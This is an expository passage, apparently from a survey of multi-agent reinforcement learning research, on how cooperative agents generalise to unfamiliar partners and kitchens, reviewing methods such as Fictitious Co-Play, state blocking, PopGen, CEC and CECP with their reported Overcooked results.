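Some guarantees are possible under assumptions about the group a partner comes from. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, assume that the group's members are *consistent* and *compatible*. Consistent means that each member has low external regret with any partner. Compatible means that any two members do about as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

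Neither assumption is enough alone. Members who are only consistent may have settled into a bad habit, so watching them wouldn't show an outsider how to do better. If members are only compatible, they may punish a single mistake forever, as Clara and Anna do, and an outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

Even with both assumptions, an agent can't expect to cooperate straight away. The members might begin every game with a secret handshake, using a few moves to signal what they want, and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an impostor. If two players each choose from 3 actions in each of 4 rounds, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible handshakes. If all are equally likely, an agent that has seen 1,000 of them will still fail 84 per cent of the time.

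Loftin and colleagues therefore let the agent study recordings of members playing with each other. It then plays an *imitate-then-commit* strategy:

1. In the opening rounds, the agent imitates the members, so that it passes the handshake and the pair reach a good arrangement.
2. It then commits to a fixed way of playing. It chooses one to which the partner's best response should leave the partner at least as well off, on average, as in the opening rounds.
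3. Since the partner is consistent, it will do about as well as that best response.

The advantage is that the agent needs to imitate only the opening. The bound on the number of recordings needed includes the factor N^(2(m+1)), where N is the number of actions and m is the number of rounds to imitate. With 2 actions, this factor is 1,024 for an opening of 4 rounds, but it would have 61 digits for a whole game of 100 rounds.

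However, the strategy guarantees the partner's payoff, not the agent's own. Loftin and colleagues expect the two to go together in practical cooperative tasks, but when interests conflict, an agent could satisfy the guarantee by sacrificing its own payoff to raise its partner's.

A different approach is to accept failure with some partners and limit the average loss. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, built a robot that infers how its partner's behaviour is changing from one interaction to the next. Some partners ignore the robot, some copy its last choice and some avoid it. Suppose the robot has trained with N partners drawn at random from a population and then stops learning. If its cost is always between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

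average cost with the population ≤ average cost with the N partners + √((D + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

D measures how far the robot's model of its partners has moved from its starting assumptions. With D = 5 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.23 for 100 partners and 0.026 for 10,000.

This guarantee covers partners who adapt, but it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. The population existed before the robot and doesn't depend on its algorithm, so nobody can design a partner to defeat that algorithm. The bound also allows the robot to do terribly with a few partners if it does well with the rest. Parekh and Losey derived the bound by adapting a standard result about labelled data, with partners in place of data points, so under these assumptions generalising to new partners is mathematically much like generalising to new images.

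Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, look at teammates who differ in measurable capabilities, such as speed or accuracy. They describe each teammate by a list of numbers and assume that rewards and transitions depend on these numbers linearly. If a team uses the policy that was best for a different team, its loss is at most

2 × (s + γdV) / (γ(1 − γ)) × Ψ

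where γ is the discount factor, d is the number of capabilities, s is the largest total reward that the capabilities can contribute in any state, V is half the highest value the original team could achieve, and Ψ is the difference between the teams, weighted by each member's influence. They prove similar bounds for when someone joins or leaves, and for when the agents misjudge each other's capabilities.

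The number of possible teams is infinite, but the loss depends only on how different the new team is. However, the bound on this loss is very loose. With γ = 0.95, two capabilities and rewards of at most 1, no team can earn a return above 20. If s = 1 and V = 10, the loss is at most 842 × Ψ. Replacing one of four equally influential cooks with someone who differs by 0.08 in each capability makes Ψ = 0.02, so the bound is about 17 points out of 20.

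The bound also assumes that the team follows one joint policy, so it doesn't address unfamiliar conventions. It can cover a new cook who walks more slowly, but not one who insists on walking the other way round the counter.

### Traps without a partner

Much of the difficulty in the impossibility results doesn't require a co-player. The problem of Clara and Anna, for example, can be recreated without the cooks. Suppose a robot on its own faces two unmarked doors that lock behind it. One leads to a kitchen where it earns 2 points per round, and the other to a kitchen where it earns 1. If the robot can't tell which is which, no policy can guarantee an expected score above 1.5 points per round in both versions of the building.

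Irreversible mistakes don't explain the main theorem, because an open-ended partner always gives the learner another chance. Loftin and Oliehoek confirm this by showing that the theorem still holds when regret compares the agent only with what an alternative could still earn after the worst possible start. But their proof doesn't require the partner to be a person or have goals, because they let its strategy be any rule and never consider its payoffs. The robot would do just as badly with a machine that has ten levers and pays out only to those who keep pulling the same one for longer than the robot will. If one allows every possible environment, a guarantee is just as impossible for an agent on its own.

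The comparison therefore depends on which restrictions are realistic. It is usually safe to assume that a kitchen responds to a new route within some fixed time, since using one door often doesn't make another slower to open. But the cook who uses fictitious play becomes slower to change just by learning in an ordinary way. The guarantees for flexible partners don't cover her, even though she isn't trying to defeat the robot and may be quite easy to work with.

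Another difference is that two learners have to forecast each other. Nachbar relates his argument to an observation that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1985. Roughly, a forecaster who is prepared for a wide enough range of processes must use a rule more complicated than any of those processes. This isn't a problem for a weather forecaster, because the weather makes no forecasts of its own. But two learners forecasting each other would each need a rule more complicated than the other's, which is impossible.

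A partner who learns can also make the robot's task easier. In the imitate-then-commit strategy, the robot has to learn only the opening, because the partner then adjusts to the robot.

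## Does training with more varied co-players help?

An agent that trains with a single partner needs to learn only one way of working. In *population training*, the agent practises with many partners that behave differently, so that an unseen partner is more likely to resemble one of them. This usually helps, but how much depends on which partners the designer chooses.

Population training normally has two stages. The designer first builds a pool of K partner policies, σ₁ to σ_K, and freezes them. A new agent then learns the policy π that maximises

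(1/K) × Σ J(π, σₖ)

where the sum runs over the pool and J(π, σₖ) is the expected return with partner k. The result is an approximate best response to the whole pool. Since the partners have stopped learning, the agent has to adapt to them.

Suppose that every partner in a robot's pool either only fetches onions or only handles dishes. The robot has four possible policies:

| The robot | Soups with an onion fetcher | Soups with a dish handler |
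|---|---|---|
| Always fetches onions | 2 | 10 |
| Always handles dishes | 10 | 2 |
| Works alone | 7 | 7 |
| Watches first, then takes the missing role | 9 | 9 |

Watching first has the highest average, 9, when the robot trains with five partners of each kind. If it trains with nine onion fetchers and one dish handler instead, always handling dishes has the highest average, 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. A robot that learned to do this would do badly with dish handlers, even though it had trained with one.

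### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a simple form of population training in Overcooked. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, each with a different random seed, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, a version that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent.
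3. Freeze all 96 versions.
4. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from the 96 in each episode.

The early versions represent less skilled partners and cost nothing extra, because training produces them anyway. They turned out to matter a great deal. These are the average deliveries per game across five kitchens:

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished agents only | Finished agents only, but with varied network designs |
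|---|---|---|---|
| Program imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The size of the pool doesn't explain the difference. An FCP agent trained with four seeds, and so 12 partners, still made 8.4 deliveries when paired with the program imitating people, while the agent trained with 32 finished partners made 4.7. Increasing the number of seeds from 32 to 128 raised the FCP score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

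Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with various agents. People delivered significantly more soups when paired with an FCP agent than with any other agent tested. The other agents included one trained alongside a model that imitated human players. This was the best earlier method, and it required recordings of people playing. Participants also preferred FCP to each alternative, though their preference for it over the agent trained with the human model was barely significant.

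The players' movements suggest why the early versions helped. People often stood still. Fully trained self-play agents rarely do this, but unskilled ones might do it often. An agent that has never met a stationary partner may not have learned to walk round one. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

In 2021, this was strong evidence that an agent could learn to work with people without any human data. Newer methods have beaten FCP in the same game, mostly by varying the training partners more deliberately.

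### Making partners differ on purpose

Separate seeds produce different conventions only by chance. *Maximum Entropy Population-based training* (MEP) instead rewards the pool for variety. It averages the partners' action probabilities in each situation and adds a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of that average. At a junction where partners can turn left or right, the bonus is zero if they all turn left and largest if half always turn left and half always turn right. But it is just as large if every partner decides by tossing a coin, so a high bonus doesn't guarantee that the partners have distinct habits.

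Another method, *CoMeDi*, adds partners that score as badly as possible with those already in the pool, which pushes the new partners towards incompatible conventions. A third, *E3T*, uses no pool. Yang and colleagues describe it as making partners by mixing the learning agent's own policy with a random one.

*Ranked policy memory* (RPM; Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reuses agents' earlier policies, as FCP does, but within a single training run. It saves the agents' policies after every update and sorts them into ranks by the return they earned in training. At the start of some episodes, every agent swaps its current policy for an old one, which the program chooses by picking a rank at random and then a policy from that rank. If the memory holds 90 policies in a weak rank and 10 in a strong rank, picking from all 100 at random gives a strong policy 10 per cent of the time, while picking the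 rank first raises this to 50 per cent.

In six Melting Pot scenarios, Qiu and colleagues report average gains of up to about 402 per cent over the same learning algorithm without the memory. The percentages are this large partly because the original scores were low. The ranks mattered most in a pure coordination game, where the agents scored 0.76 with them and 0.22 when they drew old policies without regard to rank. In a prisoner's dilemma, the scores were closer, at 10.56 and 9.78. The designer also has to choose the width of the range of returns each rank covers, and a poor choice lowered the prisoner's dilemma score to 4.24.

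*State blocking* gives partners a reason to change their routes. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, the training program picks a situation from past play, such as a cook standing on a certain tile, and penalises partners for coming near it:

partner's reward = normal reward − α / (distance from the blocked situation + ε)

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the blocked tile is on the clockwise route round the counter, the partners learn to go anticlockwise. The main agent never sees which tile is blocked and receives no penalty. It trains half the time with copies of itself and half with partners that are avoiding something.

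Some situations are unsuitable for blocking. For example, a partner that has to stay away from the plates can't serve soup, so the agent learns little from working with it. The program therefore estimates how much each block would reduce the return, and chooses a block with probability proportional to e^(−β × reduction), where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. All blocks are equally likely at first, but by the end a block that reduces the return by 1 point is about 55 times as likely as one that reduces it by 5.

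In the destination game, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must each reach a different goal. The goals can be divided among them in 24 ways. Agents that had trained together got the highest score in the comparison, 990. The following scores are for agents from separate training runs of the same method.

| Training method | Destination game | Overcooked, Counter Circuit | Overcooked, Coordination Ring |
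|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 77 | 32 | 41 |
| E3T | 131 | 38 | 98 |
| MEP | 128 | 83 | 143 |
| FCP | 236 | 107 | 166 |
| State blocking | 957 | 168 | 316 |

State blocking also did best in all five kitchens in a test with 40 people. But its developers tuned its settings separately for each environment and ran the other methods in their published form, so the table probably exaggerates its lead. Both kinds of training partner were necessary. In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 without the partners that avoid blocked situations, and to 69 without the copies.

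### Variety that calls for a different response

A large pool of co-players can still lack partners who require different responses. Two cooks may take different paths through a kitchen while both only carry onions. They would score as diverse on a measure based on movement, but the robot's best response to both is to handle the dishes.

In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in the pools that self-play and FCP produced for Overcooked. Most of the partners fetched onions, so the agents that trained with them rarely had to. The researchers tested the agents with four scripted partners that had distinct habits. The self-play and FCP agents put no onions in pots, and each scored zero with at least one partner. The CoMeDi agent had the opposite bias, with onions making up 68 per cent of the subtasks it completed.

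PopGen uses a language model to fill the pool of training partners. The model writes short descriptions of possible cooks, such as one who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and keeps those that are realistic and different from one another. It then writes a program for each description. A second model checks recordings of the program in play against its description, and the first model revises programs that don't match. An agent trained with the finished pool divided its work fairly evenly among the subtasks and took on whichever role its partner left open.

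Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct behaviours in a fixed pool of eight training partners. With one or two behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the worst partner rose substantially, to an average of 39 at best. The average score across partners levelled off after four behaviours, so a few well-chosen partners provided most of the benefit in this small kitchen.

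PopGen had the highest average score in all four games that Teiletche and colleagues tried, though in two of them its lead over CoMeDi was within the margin of error. The test also suits PopGen, because the scripted partners differ in roughly the ways that people would describe in words. In Overcooked, PopGen's score with the worst partner varied widely between runs, with an average of 31 and a standard deviation of 45. Teiletche and colleagues did not test PopGen with people.

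### Giving more weight to difficult partners

A designer can also change how often each partner appears in training. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let the training program choose the mixture of partners that is worst for the agent. If β(σ) is the share of training spent with partner σ, the agent's goal is

the highest π can achieve of [ the lowest, over all mixtures β, of Σ β(σ) · J(π, σ) ]

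In the example with nine onion fetchers and one dish handler, a robot that always handles dishes does badly with the dish handler, so the program increases that partner's share of training. Once that share exceeds one eighth, the robot does better by watching its partner first, so training rewards watching.

The worst mixture of partners can be useless for training. If one cook guards the pot so that nobody can make soup, the program could pair the robot with that cook every time. Villin and colleagues instead look for the mixture with the highest regret, the gap between the best possible score and the robot's score, as in unsupervised environment design. Nobody can score above zero with the cook who guards the pot, so the regret is zero and the program does not select that cook. But someone has to work out the best possible score for every partner.

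They compared these methods in two cooking layouts, using ten training partners that varied in selfishness and caution. They tested the methods with ten other partners made the same way and with the held-out players from Melting Pot.

| How the agent trained | New partners: average / worst | Melting Pot players: average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| With copies of itself | 117 / 7 | 101 / 29 |
| With all partners equally often | 151 / 34 | 172 / 106 |
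| With the mixture that gives the highest regret | 172 / 65 | 207 / 149 |
| With the mixture that gives the lowest score | 196 / 66 | 274 / 225 |

The agent trained with all partners equally often averaged 210 with those partners, while the agent trained on the lowest-scoring mixture averaged 267. Equal weighting directly optimises this average, so in theory no other method can beat it on that measure. The equally weighted agent had evidently not finished learning, so some of the improvement in the table probably comes from faster learning rather than better preparation for unseen partners.

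Preparing for the worst can also make an agent too cautious. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent trained on the lowest-scoring mixture faced only a constant defector by the end of training. It learned to defect and had no sensible policy for an opponent who cooperated.

Villin and colleagues prove a guarantee for new partners, but only if each of them is close to some training partner. If their action probabilities never differ by more than a total of ε, the agent's return changes by less than

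ε × T² × (largest reward) / 2

where T is the number of steps. This is of little practical use in a long game. With 400 steps, a reward of 20 per soup and ε = 0.01, the limit is 16,000 points, twice what the agent would earn by delivering a soup at every step. The proof does confirm that the guarantee depends on coverage: no choice of mixture can make up for a kind of partner that the pool lacks.

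### Working out who the partner is

A varied pool is most useful to an agent that can tell its partners apart. In ad hoc teamwork, the classic way to do this is the type inference described earlier. An agent with a memory, such as the FCP agent, can learn to do something similar by training with a population, without a list of types.

In practice, such an agent may settle for a policy that is passable with everyone. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a guessing game. In each of 16 rounds, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for a correct guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he passes. He then learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, one of 24 possible.

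If Bob knows nothing about the code, guessing loses half a point on average, so he should pass. But if he passes only the first time he sees each letter and then uses what he has learned, he averages about 12 points. To learn this policy, he has to remember past rounds and use them correctly, whereas always passing is safe and easy to learn. As the pool of Alices grew, Ni and colleagues' single best-response agent increasingly failed to adapt and fell back on a fixed, general policy.

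They therefore train several specialists and choose among them during play:

1. *Group the training partners.* Two training pairs are similar if they can exchange partners without losing much. The measure is their total score after the exchange divided by their total score before it. If two pairs each score 20 and the exchanged pairs score 18 and 16, the similarity is 34/40 = 0.85. A standard clustering method then sorts the pairs into groups.
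2. *Train a specialist for each group.* Each one has to suit only a few similar partners.
3. *Train networks to predict intentions.* For each group, a network predicts what a member would try to do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish. Another network learns from all the groups together and has to adjust its predictions to the partner it is watching.
4. *Choose during the game.* The agent finds the group whose predictions have been closest to those of the general network and uses the specialist for that group.

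The paper's title refers to *theory of mind*, psychologists' term for the ability to reason about others' beliefs and intentions. The method matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when agents could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as Ni and colleagues increased the pool from 5 partners to 75.

The test partners were new, but they came from the same learning algorithm as the training partners and differed only in their reward bonuses. Ni and colleagues did not test the method with people. The method always selects one of its groups, so, like an agent with an incomplete list of types, it has no good option for a partner who belongs to none of them.

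### Inference that leads to cooperation

Having to work out who the co-player is can also change how agents treat each other. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma that Weis and colleagues studied, learning agents learned to cooperate when they played half their games against each other and half against simple random strategies. They learned to defect when the researchers told them at the start which opponent they faced, and also when they trained only against another learner.

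In each round, the players earn 1 point each if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 and the other loses 1. The learners remember the whole game. Each simple strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The program draws all five at random between 0 and 1.

Weis and colleagues' explanation relies on *extortion*, a way of playing that makes cooperation worthwhile for the opponent but keeps most of the benefit. William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. For example, a player could cooperate with probability 0.8 after a round in which both cooperated, 0.5 after a round in which only it defected, 0.3 after one in which only the opponent defected, and never after both defected. In a long game, the average points per round would be:

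| How often the opponent cooperates | Extorter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time, at random | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Always | 1.29 | 0.43 |

The extorter always earns three times as much as the opponent, but the opponent still does better by cooperating more. Extortion therefore works on an opponent that adjusts its play to earn more, but not on one that always defects.

Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. In the first stages, they trained the agent described earlier, which learned to extort an opponent that adapted during the game but had frozen weights. This extorter averaged about 0.9 or 1.25 points per round, depending on the learning algorithm. They then trained two extorters together. Each responded to the other's extortion by cooperating more during the game, and training reinforced the change.

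In the full experiment, these effects occur at the same time. The simple strategies keep each learner adaptable, which gives the other learner a reason to influence it. A learner that knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt, and one that never meets varied opponents doesn't learn to. In both cases, the other learner's attempts to influence it have no effect, so defection earns more reward.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker than the rest. Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms. With the simpler one, some pairs of extorters began to cooperate but later went back to defecting. The other algorithm is first trained to predict 200,000 games between simple strategies. When the researchers removed those strategies from its training, they also replaced these games with random moves, so two things changed at once.

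The game is also very simple, with two players and two actions. Each player sees everything the other does, and the simple strategies consider only the previous round, so a player can learn a lot about an opponent in a few rounds. In a kitchen or on a road, it may not be clear whether someone has just cooperated, and testing a stranger by refusing to cooperate could do harm. The learners came to cooperate with partners that had trained alongside them, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they would cooperate with learners from a separate training run or with people.

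## Does training in more varied environments help with new co-players?

The methods in the previous section varied the partners and mostly kept the environment fixed. Varying the environment while keeping the partner fixed tests whether the two kinds of generalisation are separate. If they were, a robot that trained with a copy of itself in thousands of kitchens would get better at working in new kitchens but not at working with new cooks.

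### Varying levels and partners separately

In 2022, McKee and colleagues measured the effects of varying the environments and the co-players in training, using four games, including Overcooked. In Traffic Navigation, eight players cross a crowded map to reach their own goals and lose points if they collide. In HarvestPatch, six players pick apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The fourth game, Capture the Flag, has two teams of two.

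They trained agents by self-play on between 1 and 10,000 levels and tested them on 100 new ones. With about 1,000 training levels, the generalisation gap almost vanished in all four games. They then mixed agents from separate training populations. On new levels of Overcooked, a pair scored higher the more levels either agent had trained on. On a level that both agents had trained on, the best scores came from agents trained on 100 or 1,000 levels, not 10,000.

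Capture the Flag showed a similar trade-off. On new levels, the agents' skill rating rose steadily from 258 with one training level to 1,369 with 10,000. On a familiar level, it peaked at 1,245 with 100 training levels and then fell to 1,124. In HarvestPatch, the highest individual scores went to agents that had trained on few levels and joined a group that had trained on many. This may only mean that greedy agents score well when the rest of the group shows restraint.

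McKee and colleagues varied the partners by training populations of up to 8 agents, or 16 in Capture the Flag, on a single level. They measured a population's variety by its *expected action variation*, roughly how likely two of its members are to act differently in the same state. For example, if one cook walks clockwise with probability 0.8 and another with 0.1, their action probabilities differ by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

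Larger populations were more varied in every game, but the extra variety improved scores only in Overcooked and Capture the Flag. Adding a second agent produced the largest gain, and further increases in population size helped less and less. In the other two games, agents trained by self-play did as well as those from the largest populations.

The study shows that both kinds of variety can help, but it doesn't show how they combine, because the agents that saw many levels trained without other partners and the populations saw only one level. None of the agents played with people.

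### One partner, many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, asked whether varied environments could replace varied partners. Population training averages an agent's return over many partners in one kitchen. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), instead maximises

the average of J(π, π, c) over many kitchens c

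where J(π, π, c) is the expected return of policy π in kitchen c when the agent's only partner is a copy of itself.

The first test used a small game with two goal squares. Each step subtracts 1 point, and each step on which the two agents stand on different goals adds 3. In the basic layout, both goals are equally far from both agents, so a pair trained by self-play settles on a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down". A perfect agent would need three steps to reach the free goal and would then gain a net 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, scoring 2 × 97 − 3 = 191 of a possible 200, or 0.955.

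CEC agents trained with random starting and goal positions and never saw the basic layout. They scored 0.931 when paired on that layout with agents from other training runs, and did better than agents trained on it by self-play or by Fictitious Co-Play, the population method that uses partners of varied skill. Fictitious Co-Play agents could adapt to new partners in the layout they knew, but failed when the starting and goal positions changed.

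CEC's advantage shrank when the game had more solutions. In a version with two pairs of goals, and so four ways to succeed, CEC scored 0.404 with new partners in the basic layout, compared with 0.251 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.083 for self-play. CEC was still far from solving the game.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that takes the walls of one of five standard layouts and places the pots, ingredients and serving stations at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens, all of them solvable. CEC's training excluded the five original layouts, but separately trained CEC agents still scored higher on them when paired than agents from three other methods that had trained on those layouts. On 100 new kitchens from the generator, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, which makes one partner act partly at random, scored zero every time.

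The zeros show that practice with varied partners in one kitchen doesn't prepare an agent for another. They are less surprising than they look, because these agents had trained in only one kitchen. The new kitchens were also fairly similar to CEC's training kitchens, since the same generator produced both. In a later revision of *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (2024), Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues object that this amounts to training CEC on variants of the test layouts. They retrained CEC agents and tested them on 32 layouts of a different design, where the agents averaged 0.46 points, compared with the 20 points awarded for a single soup.

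Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play in two of the standard layouts. People scored significantly more with CEC agents than with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play, but less than with E3T agents, which had trained on the test layout. But they rated CEC agents as more adaptive, more consistent and less frustrating than the E3T agents.

One reason may be that CEC agents collided with people least often. An agent that gets out of the way is pleasant to work with, but it may deliver fewer soups, especially if it adapts to someone who is playing badly. After some extra training on a single layout, CEC agents improved there but got worse in new kitchens.

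### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar states?

Jha and colleagues' records of where agents walked suggest why training in varied kitchens helps agents work with new partners. In the Counter Circuit layout, one self-play agent always went clockwise round the central counter and another anticlockwise, and the two struggled together. A CEC agent used more of the kitchen and could work with both. A partner coming the other way can force an agent into places it has never been, and an agent that has practised in many kitchens is more likely to know what to do there.

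If so, some apparent failures with partners are failures to handle unfamiliar states. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb. An odd number always means one animal and an even number means the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

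Alice and Bob don't need a convention, because every bulb reveals the answer. But if Bob trains with an Alice who always presses the same button, he sees only two of the bulbs, and he fails with an Alice who prefers another button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with everyone.

To see how much of the loss in Overcooked has this cause, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents separately. At intervals, they let every pair play together, saved every tenth state, and used the saved states as starting points for further self-play. The agents therefore practised in situations that arise with unfamiliar partners, but never trained with those partners. The average scores were:

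| Layout | Ordinary self-play: trained together / apart | With saved starting states: trained together / apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 259 / 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 277 / 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 269 / 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 200 / 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 184 / 140 |

In the first two layouts, ordinary self-play agents lost almost nothing with new partners, so these layouts can hardly measure co-player generalisation. In Forced Coordination, the saved states reduced the loss from 61 points to 8.

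Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states cause most of the failures in Overcooked and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination. Their results support a weaker claim for the other two layouts, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where agents that had trained apart still scored 71 and 44 points less, respectively, than agents that had trained together. The remaining gap could come from incompatible conventions or from states that the method still missed. The experiment is also better evidence about what causes the failures than about how to prevent them, because the saved states came from games with the same agents that later served as test partners.

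*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also notes the criticism that standard coordination tests confuse coordination with a different problem. Gessler and colleagues' answer was to build a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which experience of many states isn't enough. Each cook sees only nearby squares, the recipe changes, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. There are three types of layout:

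- *Grounded coordination.* The informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to the other.
- *Test-time protocol.* There is no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a signal as they play.
- *Demonstration.* The cooks have neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can only show what to make, for instance by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

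These are the scores in the simpler layout of each type. A score can be negative because wrong deliveries cost points.

| Layout type | Self-play, trained together | Self-play, trained apart | Saved starting states, trained apart | Other-play, trained apart | Fictitious Co-Play, trained apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-time protocol | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
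| Demonstration | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Agents trained by self-play agreed on arbitrary signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish. The saved starting states helped a lot in the demonstration layout, where a partner can understand an action without a prior agreement, but much less where the cooks needed to agree on a signal. Fictitious Co-Play may have done poorly partly because its pool of partners was small.

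### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

An agent trained in varied kitchens sees many states, but it may keep the same conventions throughout. It could learn "always go clockwise" in one kitchen and follow the same rule in thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* by varying partners and environments independently.

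One experiment used a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. It tested agents with familiar and new partners, and with the goals in familiar and new positions. All the methods did well when nothing was new. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new goal positions, but their scores dropped when they met new partners. When both the partner and the positions were new, CEC agents earned about half as much as agents trained with variety in both.

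Zhang and colleagues call the combined method Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It has two stages:

1. Train several agents by self-play in many environments, as in CEC. Freeze three versions of each, from early, middle and late in training.
2. Train a new agent with these partners, again in many environments.

The first stage works only if the partners have different habits, and in Overcooked they did. When carrying an onion in a corner of Coordination Ring, some partners preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. They had all trained in a huge range of kitchens, but this had not removed their conventions.

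The finished CECP agents scored higher in cross-play than every other method compared, both on the five standard layouts and on 100 new kitchens. But the paper describes only one pool of training partners. If all the CECP agents trained with that pool, they may have learned the same habits, which would raise their scores with each other.

The tests with people don't have this problem. In a study with 73 participants, people scored significantly more with CECP agents than with any of the five alternatives, including CEC. They also rated them as more adaptive and less frustrating. The alternatives did not include E3T, which had beaten CEC in Jha and colleagues' study.

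### Predicting what happens next

CECP agents have a second task during training, which is to predict the next state. A network with a memory compresses what the agent has seen into a code. A second network uses the code and the agent's own next action to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later. Training maximises

expected return − λ × the average of −log(probability given to the state that actually follows)

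where λ sets how much the predictions count.

The next state depends on the partner's action as well as on the rules of the kitchen, so good predictions require some knowledge of the partner. In the earlier two-state kitchen, walking clockwise succeeds with probability 0.8 with the regular partner and 0.1 with the stranger. When the regular partner is present, an agent that recognises it predicts success with probability 0.8, while an agent that can't tell the two partners apart predicts 0.45. If the attempt succeeds, the prediction error is 0.22 for the first agent and 0.80 for the second. Training therefore rewards the agent for recognising its partner, even though it is never told who the partner is.

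Cross-play scores clearly fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task. They also found that a simple classifier could identify from the code whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training, and that it became more accurate as the game went on. The same test failed on a CEC agent's internal state. With human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much experience people said they had.

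The agents also acted on this information. Suppose a distant pot needs one more onion and a nearby pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to put its onion in the nearby pot, since the partner can supply the last one. With an unskilled partner, it tends to walk to the distant pot to make sure at least one soup gets cooked. But the code seems to represent the partner's general skill more than the details of what that partner will do. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand why prediction helps.

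### Why the two studies differ

Jha and colleagues concluded that training in varied environments can improve cooperation with new partners more than training with varied partners can. Zhang and colleagues found that agents trained only with varied environments end up with incompatible conventions. These results are compatible because Jha and colleagues compared CEC mainly with agents trained on a single layout, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with agents trained with both varied environments and varied partners.

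Still, CEC nearly solved the small game in the first study but had serious trouble with new partners in the small game in the second, although both games have two goals. Neither paper tests why. Recovering from a bad start may be easier in the first game, because once one agent is standing on a goal, the other only has to take the free one. In the foraging game, two agents waiting on different goals each have to guess which of them will move.

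Jha and colleagues had also tried combining E3T's partly random partners with varied kitchens. On the five standard layouts, the score fell from 131 to 28. They suggest that random partners made learning noisier and that the combination needed larger networks and longer training. CECP's partners, by contrast, were frozen and mostly competent, and the prediction task further encouraged the agent to learn about them.

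CECP also used more training in total than CEC. The paper lists 3 billion steps per agent, so six partners and the final agent would need 21 billion. CEC agents were still improving when their 3 billion steps ended, and nobody has tested how well they would perform after 21 billion.

These experiments suggest that the two kinds of generalisation overlap. A new co-player often leads an agent into unfamiliar states, and training in varied environments helps with those. This training doesn't reliably help when two agents both know how to act in a situation but have learned different conventions. Training with varied partners in a single kitchen has given agents almost no ability to work in another.

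### Choosing environments and partners together

If both kinds of variety matter, a training program could choose partners and environments together. *MAESTRO* (2023) did this by extending unsupervised environment design to games with several agents. Its teacher searches for pairs of environments and co-players where the agent has high regret. Choosing them as pairs makes sense because a cook who is easy to work with in an open kitchen may constantly get in the way in a narrow one.

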